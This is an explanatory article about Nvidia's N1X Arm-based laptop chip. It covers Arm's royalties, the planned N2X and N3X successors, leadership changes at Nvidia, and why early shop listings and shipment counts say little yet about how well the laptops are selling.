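Arm benefits when Nvidia, Qualcomm or MediaTek makes a sale, because all three license its technology. It gains most when an Arm laptop replaces an x86 one. If a buyer chooses an N1X over a Snapdragon, Arm exchanges one customer's royalty for another's. The amounts may differ, because Nvidia's chip uses CPU cores designed by Arm, while Qualcomm designs its own.

Nvidia gave Arm little public credit. Bary noted that the June press release mentioned Arm only once, in a sentence about MediaTek's experience. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, had told investors in May that AI in phones, PCs, cars and robots would "all run on Arm". Intel and AMD would dispute that for PCs, and most Windows laptops still use x86 chips.

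### Are the N2X and N3X coming?

Huang said on 2 June that Nvidia was already planning an N2X and an N3X, according to PR Times' *NVIDIA and MediaTek Unveil 'N1X' AI Chip* (2026). The article is available only as an automated summary of a press session with Huang and MediaTek's chief executive. The summary quotes Huang as saying, "We will be expanding this architecture for a long time," but gives no dates or specifications for either chip.

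A promise of later chips matters to developers. Porting a large program to Arm takes time, and few companies would do it for a platform that might disappear after one generation, as Windows RT did. A new generation would also let Nvidia replace the ageing CPU cores, the N1X's clearest weakness in tests.

Huang, the most prominent supporter of the PC project, has since resigned. Harvey Jones, the chairman of Nvidia's board, has said the board does not intend to bring Huang back as chief executive. Kress said in November that Nvidia's "roadmap is on track", but she was referring to the company as a whole. Nvidia has probably kept the PC plans, since chip development takes years and the work with MediaTek has expanded. A new permanent chief executive could still decide that the engineers would be more useful in the data-centre business.

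### How well are the laptops selling?

There was no good answer by early December, because the public evidence was mostly of manufacturers' support, not sales. On 1 June Huang claimed that "one hundred percent of the world's PC industry" had joined Nvidia, and nearly all the large Windows PC makers did announce machines. They are unlikely to have prepared so many models without expecting some demand, but they can cancel later versions if the first ones sell badly.

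Shop listings are also weak evidence. Most of the RTX Spark laptops at the Malaysian dealer EMARQUE were in stock in late November, but that could mean good supply or few buyers. Microsoft's trade-in offer is ambiguous too, because PC makers often run promotions before Christmas even for popular products.

Shipment counts would be much better evidence. Research firms such as IDC usually publish their first estimates a few weeks after each calendar quarter ends. The laptops went on sale after the third quarter of 2026 ended on 30 September, so the first estimates that could include them are due in January 2027. Those early estimates normally rank PC makers rather than processors, so they may not separate a Surface or a Dell XPS with an N1X from the rest of its maker's shipments. Estimates by processor tend to come later.

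Shipments also differ from customer purchases. If Dell sends 10,000 laptops to shops, a tracker may count all 10,000 before a customer has bought any. Shipments often look strong in the first quarter after a launch because shops are stocking up. Later quarters show more clearly whether the shops needed to reorder.

Nvidia's next results will cover the quarter ending 31 January 2027, the first in which the laptops will have been on sale throughout. That quarter has an extra week, which will make growth look slightly stronger than it is. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%. That 3% is $3.9 billion, which equals Nvidia's revenue from selling almost 8 million N1X chips if each sold for $500.
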